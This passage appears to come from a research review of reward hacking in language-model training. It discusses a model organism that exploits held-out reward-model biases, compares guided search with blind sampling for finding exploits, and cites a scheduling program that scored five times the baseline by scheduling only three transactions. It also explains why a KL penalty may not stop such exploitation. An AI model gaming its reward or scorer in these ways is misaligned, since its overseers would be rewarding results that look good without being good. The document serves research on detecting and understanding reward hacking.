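In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B. They replaced reinforcement learning with direct preference optimization, which trains a policy on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model. The resulting model again exploited the five held-out biases. Fine-tuning on high-reward responses alone did not carry over to those biases in the same way.

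Such documents give a policy a list of features to exploit without trial and error. The model began acting on held-out biases without first receiving a score for a response that showed them. However, the biases were fictional, so the experiment does not measure how much real reward a policy could gain this way. The documents also stated the biases plainly, and later training directly rewarded the model for acting on most of them. The results suggest that knowing a reward model's errors is not enough alone, but that practice in exploiting some of them can lead a policy to exploit others it knows about. Published studies describe real biases, and future language models may be trained on these studies.

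### Whether guided search is far faster

A direct measurement would run blind and guided searches against the same reward model and count how many responses each scored before finding its first exploit. None of the studies described here reports that count for both.

The rent study comes closest to comparing best-of-n and training with similar numbers of samples. Wang and colleagues drew 256 responses to each of 1,000 prompts for best-of-n, or 256,000 from each starting policy, while a training run used 307,200. In one pairing, training led to formatting exploits and best-of-n did not. But the study measured average error, not the time to a first exploit, so a few exploits could have appeared early in either method's samples. Formatting was also common in the samples, so training amplified it instead of discovering a rare behavior.

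Oved and colleagues describe a clearer discovery, although the scorer was a hand-written program rather than a reward model. In a task about scheduling 300 transactions, the best program scored five times the baseline by scheduling only three of them. One editing method found this exploit early. Independent sampling apparently missed it with the same number of tokens, since the fivefold advantage remained until the team checked the programs. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the exploit. A different editing method made as many proposals on the same task, but all 40 of its winning programs scheduled every transaction.

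The rarity of exploits also limits how much time guidance can save. If one in 50 of a policy's responses is an exploit, blind sampling finds one in about 50 tries, and no method can be more than 50 times faster. Guided search can be far faster only when exploits are rare under blind sampling and share a feature that a search can recognize, and the searcher looks for that feature. The calculations and the bias search make it plausible that some exploits of real reward models meet these conditions, but we can't infer from them how many do or what the typical speedup is.

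### Exploits that a policy may never reach

Training can reinforce only the responses that a policy produces. If a style occurs once in 10 million responses, a run of 307,200 samples has about a 3% chance of containing it, unless training first makes it more common. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy found no triple spaces in the responses they checked from those sampled for their bias search, but their rewriting model succeeded in adding them in 99% of attempts. An editor could therefore easily exploit the triple-space bias, even though sampling was very unlikely to reveal it.

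A policy could still arrive at a rare style by small steps, but only if the steps score well. On the bias search's route, typing errors and doubled words both lowered the score, so policy training would have moved away from them before it reached the spacing.

The KL penalty does not necessarily prevent a policy from using an exploit. If the starting policy writes in some style once in a billion responses, writing in that style every time produces a KL divergence of log(10⁹), or about 21 nats. At the penalty strength of 0.005 that Wang and colleagues used, this reduces the reward by only about 0.1 standard deviations. If training happened to find an exploit of this kind that greatly increased the reward, the gain would easily exceed the penalty.

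The bias search has a similar weakness in its first round, because it proposes features from the responses it reads. To test this, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy planted known biases toward certain openings, headings and lists in a reward model. The search proposed the right feature most reliably when a substantial share of the responses had it and a substantial share did not. It often succeeded even when random noise was large compared with the planted bias. Each condition had only ten trials, so the exact rates are uncertain. A weak bias toward a common feature may be easier to find than a strong bias toward a rare one. The search can reach features that no sampled response contains mainly through later rounds of variation.

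The reward-model errors that a policy can reach can also change while the reward model stays the same. A user may write a prompt with triple spaces, and a policy that imitates the user's formatting will then produce a response that the reward model overrates, which training can reinforce.
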